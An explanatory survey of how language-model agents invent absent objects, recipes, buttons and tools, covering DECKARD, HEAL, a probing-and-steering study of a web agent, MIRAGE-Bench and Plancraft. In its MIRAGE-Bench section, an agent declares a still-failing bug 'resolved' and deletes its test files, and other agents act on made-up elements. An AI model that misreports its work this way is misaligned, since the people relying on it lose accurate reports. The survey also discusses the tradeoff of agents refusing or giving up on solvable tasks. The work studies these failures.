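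DECKARD does not use Codex again once it has the graph. It then repeats two phases, which Nottingham and colleagues call Dream and Wake. In the Dream phase, it looks for items that the graph places one step beyond those the agent has already obtained. Suppose the agent can make planks and the goal is a wooden pickaxe. Sticks and doors both come next in the graph, but only sticks are on the predicted path to the pickaxe, so DECKARD ignores doors.

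In the Wake phase, the agent repeats the steps it knows, then explores to try to obtain the new item. If it succeeds, the software replaces the predicted links to that item with what the agent actually used, and marks the item as verified. DECKARD corrected Codex's mistaken entry for glass this way, but the mistake delayed the agent. When the researchers gave it the true graph from the start, it learned to make glass much sooner and went on to make glass bottles, which no other version did.

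Codex's guessed graph saved far more time than its errors wasted. DECKARD learned to craft a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps in the game, while the same agent without the graph took 32 million. The unguided agent trained add-ons for an average of fifteen collectable items along the way, most of them irrelevant to a pickaxe. The advantage was smaller when the agents explored without a target, where the unguided one took about twice as long to discover that a wooden pickaxe can mine cobblestone. Once trained, both versions succeeded equally often at the crafting tasks.

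Nottingham and colleagues also tested how wrong the graph could be before it stopped helping. They started with the true graph and added or removed links at different rates, with at least three runs for each setting. Each added link made sand an extra ingredient, and the removals took away an ingredient, a tool or the crafting table. DECKARD learned to make a stone pickaxe faster than the unguided agent even when the graph had large errors.

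That is good evidence, but only for one target and one kind of false ingredient. Sand is a real material that the agent can collect, so a recipe that wrongly includes it causes only a detour. An invented ingredient would be worse, because the agent could never find it.

### When the false recipe stays

DECKARD corrects a recipe only after it has obtained the item. If an attempt fails, the prediction stays in the graph, and later plans may use it again. If a predicted recipe includes an invented ingredient, DECKARD might therefore never obtain the item or anything made from it.

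As a partial safeguard, the software stops prioritizing the predicted next steps after a set number of failed attempts at them and lets the agent explore from any item it has verified. The agent may then find the right recipe by chance. But the failures don't remove the false recipe, and they don't show whether the recipe was wrong or the agent used the wrong action, such as crafting something it should have smelted.

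Lee and colleagues measured the consequences with their own adaptation of DECKARD, starting from the graph written by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Errors in that graph made 51 items unobtainable for an agent that followed it. After 400 episodes, DECKARD had learned the correct requirements for only a quarter of those items, and for none of 12 items that depended on an invented item. In response, Lee and colleagues built XENON, an agent that also revises recipes after repeated failures.

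## HEAL: household tasks that name absent objects

Voyager's copper sword and the ingredients in Qwen's recipe graph came from the models. A user can also name a missing object, for example by telling a household robot to put the knives in the dishwasher when the house has no dishwasher. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) created mismatches between the instruction and the objects in the room to test how language models handle such requests.

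### How the test set works

Chakraborty and colleagues started with only the goal-interpretation step of Embodied Agent Interface, a benchmark of household tasks by Li and colleagues. The prompt contains an instruction and a list of the objects in the room, with each object's current and possible states. The model turns these into formal goals, such as "the washing machine is on" or "the soap is inside the washing machine". Other software would then plan the actions. A goal that names an absent object is impossible to achieve, as with Voyager's copper sword.

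The instructions come from two simulators. The 338 from VirtualHome cover activities such as writing an email, where the model may have to infer that the task involves a computer and a keyboard. The 100 from BEHAVIOR describe more literal tasks, such as placing a modem under a table. Chakraborty and colleagues changed these prompts in four ways to produce 2,574 test cases.

- **Distractor.** GPT-4o added up to three absent objects to the instruction without changing the task. For example, "find the basket of clothes" became "find the basket of clothes past the microwave".
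- **Removed object.** The researchers deleted something the task needs from the room list, such as the washing machine from a laundry task.
- **Synonym.** GPT-4o renamed the objects in the list, so that "washing machine" became "washer". The instruction kept the old name.
- **Unrelated room.** The researchers replaced the whole list with objects from another scene. The model might have to put soap into a washing machine in a room with only a table and a plate.

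With a distractor or a synonym, the original goals are still correct. In the other two cases, Chakraborty and colleagues count only a refusal or an empty plan as correct.

### Counting absent objects

The study uses two measures, both borrowed from research on image descriptions:

CHAIR = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

POPE = planted absent objects mentioned / all planted absent objects

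Suppose the instruction includes a microwave, a dishwasher and a vacuum cleaner as distractors, and the model's goals mention soap, clothes, a washing machine and the dishwasher. One of the four objects mentioned is absent, so CHAIR is 25%. One of the three distractors appears, so POPE is 33%.

Both measures count some harmless answers as hallucinations. When an instruction warned the robot not to bump into an absent printer, one model wrote the goal of not touching the printer, which was counted. Writing "bucket" when the list has "pail" also counts, although the object is there. DECKARD's software translated such alternative names before scoring them.

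A separate measure covers impossible states, such as a chair that is "ARRANGED" when the simulator has no such state. These were less common, usually under 10% of the states mentioned.

### Which mismatches caused the most errors

The 12 models date from 2024 and early 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears twice in the table because Chakraborty and colleagues ran it with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The figures are POPE scores for VirtualHome, in percent, with averages for both simulators at the bottom.

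| Model | Distractor | Removed object | Synonym | Unrelated room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61 | 37 | 27 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 57 | 38 | 31 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81 | 47 | 28 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73 | 48 | 17 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 14B | 51 | 40 | 26 | 70 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19 | 36 | 26 | 67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 47 | 22 | 60 |
| Mistral Large | 9 | 55 | 17 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 31 | 27 | 61 |
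| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 46 | 37 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0 | 51 | 8 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 5 | 39 | 20 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 8 | 7 | 20 |
| Average, VirtualHome | 29 | 40 | 23 | 59 |
| Average, BEHAVIOR | 6 | 13 | 3 | 12 |

In VirtualHome, the unrelated room produced the highest rate in 10 of the 13 rows. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that smaller models hallucinate more, but this holds mainly for distractors. In the unrelated room, Mistral Large and GPT-4o did about as badly as Llama 3 8B.

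In BEHAVIOR, the unrelated room was far worse than a single removed object by CHAIR, with averages of 32% and 4%, but no worse by POPE. CHAIR's denominator, the number of objects a plan mentions, probably explains much of this. When one object is missing, a plan still mentions the other real objects the task needs, and these keep CHAIR low. In an unrelated room, none of the objects the task needs are present, so a model that writes any plan for it will score badly.

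### What "40 times" compares

Chakraborty and colleagues report that their test set produces hallucination rates "up to 40×" higher than the unmodified prompts. They don't identify the two rates behind this figure, and no pair in their results gives exactly 40. The ratio also varies widely between models. With the unrelated room in VirtualHome, CHAIR rose from 19.7% to 57.1% for the DeepSeek version of Llama and from 1.0% to 36.8% for GPT-4o. Both increases are about 36 or 37 percentage points, but CHAIR roughly tripled for the DeepSeek version of Llama and rose about 37-fold for GPT-4o.

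Low starting rates can produce even larger ratios. Qwen2.5's rate in BEHAVIOR rose from 0.41% to 63.1%, a ratio of about 154. Eight of the 13 rows for BEHAVIOR start at zero, so they have no ratio. The averages for VirtualHome are more informative, with CHAIR rising from 3.6% to 38.4%, a ratio of about 11.

### Does naming an object make the model assume it exists?

The instruction "turn on the washing machine" presupposes, or takes for granted, that there is a washing machine. People sometimes adjust their beliefs to fit a false presupposition, which linguists call accommodation (*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, 2025). A language model might do something similar by continuing from the instruction and ignoring the list of objects.

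The results support only part of this explanation. Mentioning an object was often enough for a small model to include it in its goals, as the distractors show. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet included almost none of the distractors and 46% of the removed objects. The difference is that the task needed the removed objects. This doesn't prove that Claude left out the distractors because they were absent, since a microwave doesn't belong in the goals of a laundry task even if the room has one.

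In another example, the researchers removed both the soap and the washing machine, and the model put only the washing machine in its goals. The instruction named both, so naming can't be the whole cause. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the difference to how often words occur together in training data. The comparison between simulators also suggests that naming isn't the only cause, because BEHAVIOR had much lower hallucination rates even though its instructions state the objects more directly. However, the simulators differ in other ways too.

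The study doesn't separate tasks that name a missing object from tasks that only imply it. A better test would compare "put the clothes in the washing machine" with "wash the clothes" in a room without a washing machine. If models invented the machine equally often in both cases, needing the machine would matter more than naming it.

The other half of the explanation, that models ignore the list, fits the evidence poorly. Chakraborty and colleagues print reasoning from the two small DeepSeek models, and several examples mention that the object is missing. In one, the washing machine "isn't listed in the initial objects, but it's implied", because the task involved loading clothes into it. This is close to accommodation, since the model resolved the conflict by assuming that the room contained the object named in the instruction.

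The two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash point the same way. Thinking reduced errors with distractors and synonyms, where a sensible plan exists. It increased them when a needed object was missing, from 39% to 51% with one object removed and from 47% to 62% in the unrelated room. More reasoning seems to have given the model more chances to justify the missing object. This is a comparison within one model, though, and written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what produced an answer. (A study of a web agent looked for this kind of conflict inside the model itself.)

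Some robots reach for absent objects because they are repeating a memorised movement, not because of how the instruction is worded. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested a model that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. The robot reached for the place where a bottle of salad dressing usually stood, even after the researchers had removed the bottle. With the bottle back in place, the robot made nearly the same movements when the instruction was just "xxx".

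### Plans with no absent objects can still be wrong

A model can avoid every absent object and still fail to recognise that a task is impossible. One model, told to turn on a missing washing machine, set the goal of turning on the shower. Another noted that there was no cat to pick up, then chose to pick up a pair of trousers. Neither answer counts as a hallucination, because showers and trousers were on the lists.

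Chakraborty and colleagues therefore checked how often five of the larger models refused or returned an empty plan in VirtualHome, counting only answers that named no absent objects. The rate ranged from 17% for Mistral Large to 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash in the unrelated room, and from 3% to 20% when only some objects were removed. The low hallucination rates in the table thus overstate how well the models handled impossible tasks. Plancraft also tests impossible tasks, using recipes.

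Scoring every partial plan as wrong may be too strict when only one object is missing. If the soap is missing, a user might still want the clothes put in the washing machine. But turning on a shower instead of the washing machine is clearly wrong.

### Telling the model what is missing

No simulator carried out any of these goals, so no model saw a step fail. The main results measure first proposals, so they can't show how many of the errors would remain after an attempt to act on them. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that a robot could go looking for a nonexistent refrigerator, but they did not observe this.

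HEAL tested one round of written correction with three of the smaller models in VirtualHome. A general message told the model that its answer was inconsistent with the scene. A specific one named the absent objects it had used. In the unrelated room, the general message reduced POPE from 66–71% to 55–61%, and the specific one to 25–42%. The specific message worked much better for distractors, leaving at most 5%.

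That difference makes sense because deleting a distractor leaves a complete plan, while deleting the absent objects when the room is unrelated to the task leaves nothing to do. Both messages also included the instruction to "refine your answer", which may have encouraged the model to write another plan. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't try telling the model that it could refuse.

Giving models a picture of the room as well as the list helped a little. In three models that accept images, the use of distractors fell by 5 to 9 percentage points compared with the list alone.

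An earlier experiment by Li and colleagues did include feedback on failed plans, but for possible tasks. GPT-4o could revise each plan up to three times after an error message. Its success rate rose from 65.2% to 77.4%, mostly because it left out fewer necessary steps. The hallucination rate was 1.3% both before and after, too low to show whether the messages could correct such errors. Feedback may not always correct them, since Wang, Leong and colleagues found in *Seeing Isn't Believing* that embodied agents often keep an earlier belief even after an observation contradicts it.

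### Newer models and permission to refuse

More recent models still had trouble with absent objects. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) showed models photographs of real scenes with instructions such as "Give me the rubber duck" when there was no duck. Across 1,250 such instructions, GPT-5.4 declined or asked for clarification 10.4% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 59.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75.2%. The models saw only one image per instruction and received no feedback, so these responses are also first proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

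GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller version, also did worse with reasoning. It declined 12.7% of the requests for absent objects without reasoning and 4.6% at the highest reasoning setting.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in Yeke and colleagues' test, although it had used most of the absent objects in HEAL's unrelated rooms. The tests measure different things, but the answer format may have affected the results. HEAL asked for a set of formal goals, while Yeke and colleagues let the model reply in ordinary sentences, so it could easily say "I don't see a duck".

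Explicit permission to decline had a much larger effect than HEAL's general correction. On 1,000 instructions that also included ambiguous and contradictory requests, it raised the share that GPT-5.4 Mini declined from 15.4% to 88.3%. But the model should have declined every instruction in this test, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Yeke and colleagues didn't measure how many ordinary tasks the new prompt would make the model refuse.

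A robot that has to search for things faces that risk. In *VLN-NF* (2026), a navigation benchmark, agents look for objects that may not be there and can report "NOT-FOUND". Simply adding this option can make an agent give up before it has explored enough to know that the object is missing.

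## A web agent that clicks on missing buttons

The absent objects in HEAL often came from the user's instruction, but a model can also invent one unprompted, even when it has a complete list of valid options. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (November 2026) examined a small model's internal activity to find out why it often chose actions that weren't on such a list. The model was browsing live websites, not playing a game, but naming an element that isn't on the list is the same error as trying to craft an acacia axe. The website errors are easier to interpret in one respect, because this model's prompt listed every valid action, whereas GPT-4 may not have known which axes exist in Minecraft.

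### Inventing what the plan needs

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024 with 7 billion parameters. At each step, its prompt contained the task, a text summary of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of available actions. Each action had a type, such as a click, and a selector, the code that identifies an element on the page. The prompt included an instruction in capital letters not to output anything that wasn't on the list. The model wrote one sentence of reasoning and then the action, copying the selector from the list.

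The researchers collected 2,071 actions from 300 episodes, and 32.6% of them, or about 675, were hallucinated. Most often, the model named an element, such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find", that wasn't on the page. Asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's website, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't among the listed elements. It could have clicked the "Shop" link at the top of the page instead.

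According to the researchers, the model commits to a strategy and then names the element the strategy requires, whether or not the page has one. The acacia axe may instead have come from patterns in real item names. The study doesn't report how many of the 675 actions fit the "Search" pattern. Some of the others could be copying errors, since a selector with one wrong character would also count as off the list.

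The researchers found some support for their explanation with the logit lens, a method that translates a model's intermediate activity into words. Qwen processes text through 28 layers, and normally only the last layer's result becomes a word. When the model hallucinated an action, the method translated the activity of the last seven layers into words such as "Search", "Enter" and "Find". One of these layers often produced the Chinese word for "search" before the later ones switched to English. This suggests that the model arrived at the idea of searching before arriving at a label.

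In an earlier paper, *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, three of the same researchers (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 nano carry out plans on live websites. When the model had to write out each action in full, 34.0% of its actions were invalid. When it only had to give the number of an action on a list, and so couldn't write down an invented element, the figure fell to 2.0%. However, it tended to pick arbitrarily from the list when it was unsure.

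A third version let the model search Google or go directly to a web address, and only 3.0% of its actions were invalid. But 32% of the addresses it tried to visit did not exist, and more than 16% of its actions took place outside the website it was supposed to use. Changing the interface shifted the errors from invented buttons to invented addresses, which fits the idea that the problem begins with the plan.

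### Predicting the error before the first word

As Qwen reads its prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

p(hallucination) = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples, and σ again maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained probes on 1,433 actions and tested them on 356 actions from other episodes.

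The best probe had an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.80 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. This means that, given one hallucinated and one valid action picked at random, the probe has an 80% chance of scoring the hallucinated one higher. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The share of actions the probe classifies correctly can differ from 80%, because it also depends on where the researchers set the cutoff.

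The probe makes its prediction before the model writes its sentence of reasoning, so the sentence is unlikely to cause the error. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) also uses linear probes to detect a model's choice of action before its reasoning begins.

But a probe only finds a correlation. The model might not have chosen an action yet, and the probe might be responding to something about the page that makes a hallucination likely, such as a long list with nothing that suits the task. The researchers had to change the activity to find out whether it affects the model's choice.

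### Steering the model back to the list

Steering adds a fixed vector to a layer's numbers while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

Here v has length 1 and points toward the probe's "valid" side, and α sets the steering strength. The researchers steered at three points in the text. In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of hallucinated actions that became valid, and the second is the percentage of valid actions that became hallucinated.

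| Point of steering | α = 10 | α = 20 | α = 40 | α = 60 | α = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt (layer 18) | 14.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 1.5 | 41.5 / 10.8 | 29.3 / 29.5 | 0 / 100 |
| Start of the selector field (layer 17) | 43.9 / 0 | 75.6 / 3.1 | 85.4 / 7.0 | 48.8 / 30.2 | 0 / 96.9 |
| Start of the selector itself (layer 18) | 14.6 / 4.6 | 46.3 / 10.1 | 46.3 / 19.4 | 12.2 / 57.4 | 0 / 100 |

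The best result, 85% fixed and 7% broken, came from steering just before the model named an element, after it had written its reasoning and chosen between clicking and typing. Steering at the end of the prompt fixed at most 41.5%. These results support the view that the model commits to a missing element before it writes the element's name, and suggest that the commitment is only partly formed when the model starts writing.

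The test was small. Every fix rate in the table is a multiple of 1/41, so the 85.4% rate probably represents 35 of 41 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 93%.

"Fixed" means only that the new action was on the list. When Huang and colleagues matched free text to permitted steps, more plans could run but human judges rated fewer of them as correct. Steering could have a similar effect, and the researchers who steered the agent don't report whether it completed more tasks.

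The benefit of steering also depends on how often the model hallucinates. At this study's rates, 1,000 actions would include 326 hallucinated and 674 valid ones. Steering all of them would fix about 278 and break about 47, reducing the share of invalid actions from 32.6% to about 9.5%. If a better model hallucinated in only 2% of its actions, the same steering would raise its share of invalid actions to about 7%. Steering every action would reduce errors only if the model hallucinated more than about 7.6% of the time. An agent could break fewer valid actions by steering only when the probe predicts an error.

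Software can of course detect every off-list action without a probe, so the probe is more useful as evidence about the cause.

Steering also worked less well when the prompt's format changed. The researchers replaced the JSON list with a numbered one and told the model to answer in the new style, keeping the tasks, selectors and vector the same. The fix rate fell from 85.4% to 58.1%, while the break rate stayed at 7.0%. The vector therefore seems to encode something about the format as well as the hallucination.

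### No single part to repair

The researchers also looked for the parts of the model responsible for the error. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms it. They tried strengthening sets of attention heads and weakening feed-forward networks. Their best combination tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the hallucinations and broke 2.4% of the valid actions.

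Damaging single parts of the model didn't reproduce the error either. Multiplying one feed-forward network's output by ten made valid actions invalid, but the model wrote garbled code instead of naming a plausible element like "Search".

Activation patching is a way to find which part of the input affects a model's answer. Researchers corrupt some of the input, then restore the model's original internal values at one place at a time and measure how much of the original answer returns. Here they measured the probability of the word "Search" in actions where the model had invented a search element. It was 0.67 when they corrupted the task description but only 0.33 when they corrupted the action list, so the list influenced the model's choice of "Search" even though the word wasn't on it.

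The researchers couldn't tell which property of the list was responsible. Restoring the last layer produced the largest recovery, 0.36, but this reveals little about the cause because that layer's values feed directly into the output, so restoring them nearly restores the answer. The relevant input also varied between actions. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same selector before and could copy it from its history even when the list was corrupted.

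Another experiment tested what happens when the model's preferred option disappears. The researchers took valid first actions, deleted each one from its list and ran the step again. The model hallucinated in only 38% of cases and otherwise chose something else from the list, so losing a preferred option often isn't enough to make it invent one. Many of the deleted actions may have had easy substitutes, though, such as another link to the same page. Plan-driven invention is still a plausible explanation for the missing search boxes.

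The researchers had hoped to use these pairs of runs for more patching, but the runs diverged too quickly. At the next step, the two versions chose the same action only 28% of the time, and they were often on different pages. The study shows that the error is predictable and that steering can often prevent it, but it doesn't locate the cause.

### Larger models and games

These results come from one small model, but researchers have found similar signals in others. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect errors in tool calls, the commands that language models send to other software. They used 18 open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The probes reached an AUC above 0.80 in most of the models they analysed, and the average AUC was about 0.06 higher for the 70-billion-parameter models than for those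 with about 8 billion. However, the probes read each model's activity after it had finished writing the call, so these results don't show an early commitment.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that probes could detect whether a task required a tool before the model started writing, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models, regardless of their size. However, deciding whether to use a tool is different from inventing a tool that doesn't exist.

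Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) report the closest comparison in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They gave models a list of tools and renamed the correct one, for example from "book_flight" to "trip_reservation", without changing its description. Errors rose from 22.7% to 50.4% in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama and from 19.4% to 47.5% in a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Four stronger, more recent models made fewer errors, but their error rates still rose from 3.9–8.6% to 19.6–31.4%. These figures include calls to the wrong real tool as well as to tools that don't exist.

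Qi and colleagues also measured each model's habits by removing the list and asking the model ten times which tool it would call. The more consistently a model named the same tool, the more errors it made when the list offered a differently named one. Probes on the two smaller models predicted these errors before the models wrote anything, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.81. This suggests that a model might ignore a list because it habitually uses a particular tool name, as well as because its plan needs a missing item, such as the search box in Qwen's web plans.

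Two existing steering methods did worse here than in the web study. They reduced errors by 7 to 8 percentage points with the original tool names but increased them by 2 to 7.5 points after the renaming. Qi and colleagues' own method, which increases the model's attention to the current list whenever a probe detects a conflict, worked better. It reduced Llama's error rate with renamed tools from 50.4% to 8.6% and helped in all six versions of the tool list they tested. So a correction can still work after some changes to the prompt if it directs the model to the list instead of steering it in a fixed direction.

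It is unclear whether any of this applies to Minecraft. The web researchers argue that embodied agents would pose the same difficulties for their methods, but they cite other studies and didn't test a game. An agent choosing from a printed list of craftable items would be comparable to the web agent, but Voyager's task proposer had no such list when it suggested a copper sword. If a model never learned that an item doesn't exist, it may have no internal conflict for a probe to detect and no list for a correction to direct it to.

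### MIRAGE-Bench and the failures already in the prompt

An agent can usually try again after an invalid action, with the failure now in its history. MIRAGE-Bench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that defines hallucination strictly, tests whether models use that information. It covers six situations in which agents tend to hallucinate: a colleague asks the agent something it can't know, an action leaves the page unchanged, the goal is impossible, the instructions are misleading, the history contains repeated or failed actions, or a pop-up appears.

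Zhang and colleagues ran agents on existing web and coding benchmarks and saved the whole prompt at steps where it contained one of these traps and enough information to avoid it. Every model then received the same saved prompts and wrote only the next action, so the runs could not diverge. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored each response's reasoning and action as 2 for faithful, 1 for incomplete or 0 for hallucinated. Its scores matched human scores on 75.6% of 160 cases, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

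The impossible goals most resemble the missing search box. In one, the agent had to sort a list by "Heavy shoulder", a column name that the benchmark's software had made up from random words. The agent could have reported the task as infeasible, but it clicked an element labelled "a265" and commented that it was "assuming" this was the right one.

The table shows how often, in percent, models from 2024 and early 2025 hallucinated in three of the situations. It includes the model from the web study.

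| Model | Impossible goal | Repeated action in history | Error in history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.7 | 35.1 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 43.8 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.1 | 43.5 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 34.5 | 31.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.2 | 33.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.1 | 22.7 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.7 | 32.5 | 18.5 |

For the repeated actions, the saved prompt showed that the agent had already done the same useless thing three or six times. One agent had clicked element 1492 three times while looking for an old order. No such element existed, and the agent clicked it again. (XENON has a mechanism for repeated failures of this kind.)

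The cases with an error in the history all come from programming tasks. The agent had tried to fix a bug and then ran a test, and the output showed that the bug was still there or that something else had broken. The agent's response counted as faithful if it continued debugging, and as a hallucination if it declared the bug fixed or submitted its work. In one case the error message was almost the same as before, but the agent wrote that the error "has been resolved" and deleted its test files.

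A model may therefore ignore feedback even when it is in the prompt. But these rates don't show how often agents ignore errors in general, because Zhang and colleagues chose cases where an agent had already done so. That agent was based on GPT-4o. When GPT-4o, possibly in a different version, received the same prompts again, it hallucinated in only 31.1% of them, so a second attempt from the same point would often have avoided the mistake.

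## Plancraft: crafting tasks that cannot be done

The agents in MIRAGE-Bench overlooked error messages that were already in their prompts. In Plancraft, a crafting test by Dagan and colleagues, many failed actions produce no message. The test leaves out walking, digging and fighting, so any failure is in the crafting. About a sixth of the tasks have no solution, and the agent can end a task by declaring it impossible.

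### The crafting screen

The agent receives a text list of the items in 46 slots. Slots A1 to C3 form the crafting grid, I1 to I36 hold the inventory, and slot 0 holds the output. When the items in the grid match a recipe, the product appears in slot 0. The agent finishes by moving the product to the inventory, which uses up the ingredients.

Only two actions change the screen. "Move" transfers a quantity of an item from one slot to another, and "smelt" heats an item in a furnace and puts the result in a chosen slot. The researchers can also switch on "think", "search" and "impossible". "Think" lets the model write down its reasoning, and "search" looks up a recipe. Unlike Voyager, a Plancraft agent has to lay out the ingredients itself, so a false recipe directly causes a failure.

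To create a task, software picks a target item, works backward through its recipes to the raw materials, and puts them in the inventory along with 4, 8 or 16 irrelevant items. The agent has 30 steps.

Dagan and colleagues also wrote a conventional planning program as a reference. It follows one chain of recipes as far as it will go before trying another, and keeps the shortest chain that reaches the target. It then turns each recipe into moves and smelts. They used it to check that the solvable tasks have solutions, and to measure how many unnecessary actions an agent takes:

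extra actions = average of (agent's actions − planner's actions), over the tasks the agent completed

With only the two basic actions, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.48 extra actions, but it completed just 7% of the solvable tasks. An agent can also use fewer actions than the planner, because the planner smelts items one at a time and never combines moves across recipes.

### Scoring "impossible"

For an impossible task, the software removes key materials from the inventory. The agent succeeds only by declaring the task impossible. Declaring a solvable task impossible ends it as a failure. The score for these declarations is F1:

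F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of impossible tasks the agent declares impossible, FP the number of solvable tasks it declares impossible, and FN the number of impossible tasks it misses. The main experiments used 117 tasks, 20 of them impossible. An agent that declared every task impossible would score 40/137, or about 0.29, so a score near 0.3 shows almost no ability to distinguish impossible tasks from solvable ones.

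The target items in these tasks are real, so the crafting is infeasible rather than hallucinated. But an agent needs to know the true recipe to tell that an ingredient is missing. If it has the recipe wrong, it may give up on a solvable task or keep working on an impossible one.

Dagan and colleagues list 13 earlier interactive benchmarks for comparison, and only WebArena, a set of web tasks, includes any that are impossible. More recently, *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included unsolvable tasks among its 4,209 cases, and *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) examined whether agents abstain from such tasks.

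### Failures without a message

Plancraft returns an error message in these cases:

| Action | What triggers a message |
|---|---|
| Move | The source and target are the same slot; either slot is invalid; the target is slot 0; the quantity is not between 1 and 64; the format is wrong |
| Smelt | The same errors as for "move" |
| Search | No recipe has that name; the format is wrong |
| Think | The format is wrong |
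| Impossible | The format is wrong |

Most of these messages are about how the model wrote the command. Only the search message depends on which items exist, so only it would show that there is no acacia axe. No message mentions a wrong recipe or a missing ingredient.

Plancraft returns the goal and the current inventory after every legal action, even one that achieves nothing. Dagan and colleagues note that the agent has to recognise for itself that its actions aren't working. The only clue in the prompt is that the recipe is incorrect if the item is missing from slot 0.

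Letting the models think almost eliminated error messages, but they still failed most of the tasks. Llama 3.3 70B triggered 2.88 messages per task with only the basic actions and 0.03 when it could also think, but its success rate only rose from 18% to 26%. For Llama 3.1 8B, messages fell from 6.85 to 0.20 per task and success rose from 4% to 6%. Most of the remaining failures therefore produced no error message, so judging these agents by their rejected actions would make them look far more reliable than they were.

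An agent can notice silent failures more easily if it predicts the result of each action. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) shows a plan for the text game TextCraft that lists the expected reply beside every step, such as "Got 4 sand". A different reply would show that the step had failed. The agent in *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) instead writes code from its experience. After crafting pink terracotta in Plancraft, it stored the recipe slot by slot, with a procedure that checks the grid for missing, wrong or extra items. The agent can later use this code to work out why the output slot is empty.

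### Two attempts at the same block

Dagan and colleagues show several attempts by Llama 8B to make light gray glazed terracotta, a decorative block. The inventory already held light gray terracotta, so the model only had to smelt it.

In one attempt with "think", the model's first thought included smelting, which Dagan and colleagues count as identifying the right action. But the rest of the thought was wrong. It listed another glazed terracotta as a required ingredient, described both ingredients as missing, and suggested that a dye might be needed. The model then produced four more thoughts with false ideas, including making black dye from a black bed, and moved an irrelevant item before it smelted the terracotta and completed the task. The smelting may have been the first step of its dyeing plan, but the task ended before it could continue.

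In another attempt with the same inventory, the model first decided it needed four light gray terracotta and some clay. It overlooked the terracotta it had and planned to make more from gray concrete powder and water. It also treated water as an ingredient of the powder, so it set out to craft water, which has no recipe in Minecraft. (Concrete powder is made from dye, sand and gravel, as the plan in *Plan-and-Patch* shows for the pink kind.) One of its actions was a legal but useless smelt, and the environment returned only the goal and inventory in response. The model kept going until it ran out of steps.

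These false recipes appeared only in the model's thoughts, never as commands, so the environment could not reject them. Each one created a need for another. The attempts may have differed by chance, since the model generated text with some randomness.

When the model could also search, it looked up the block, read that it should smelt light gray terracotta, and did so at once.

### How much recipes helped

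The search tool returns a correct recipe for any real item, including the slot for each ingredient. This is a best case, because a search of real web pages could miss the recipe or return the wrong one. The table shows the percentage of solvable tasks completed as the researchers added each option. The last two columns are for the version with all the options. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

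| Model | Basic actions | Plus thinking | Plus search | Plus "impossible" | Solvable tasks declared impossible | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 6 | 22 | 12 | 85 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 26 | 67 | 65 | 8 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 10 | 23 | 20 | 60 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7 | 10 | 29 | 25 | 71 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12 | 20 | 52 | 48 | 51 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 30B | 27 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 68 | 0.38 |
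| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 40 | 39 | 41 | 41 | 0 | 0.00 |

For every model except the fine-tuned one, search helped more than thinking. Llama 70B gained 8 points from thinking and another 41 from search. Its success rate on shaped recipes, in which each ingredient must go in a particular square, rose from 25% to 80%. Many of its earlier failures must have come from not knowing the recipes.

Unlike the other models, Qwen3 always reasons before it answers, even without the "think" action. Adding the action lowered its score. It also searched less than once per task on average, so it made little use of the available recipes.

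Fine-tuning on 1,145 of the planner's solutions raised the model's success with the basic actions from 4% to 40%. However, the fine-tuned model almost never used "think" or "search" and never declared a task impossible. The planner's solutions contained none of these actions.

### Giving up on solvable tasks

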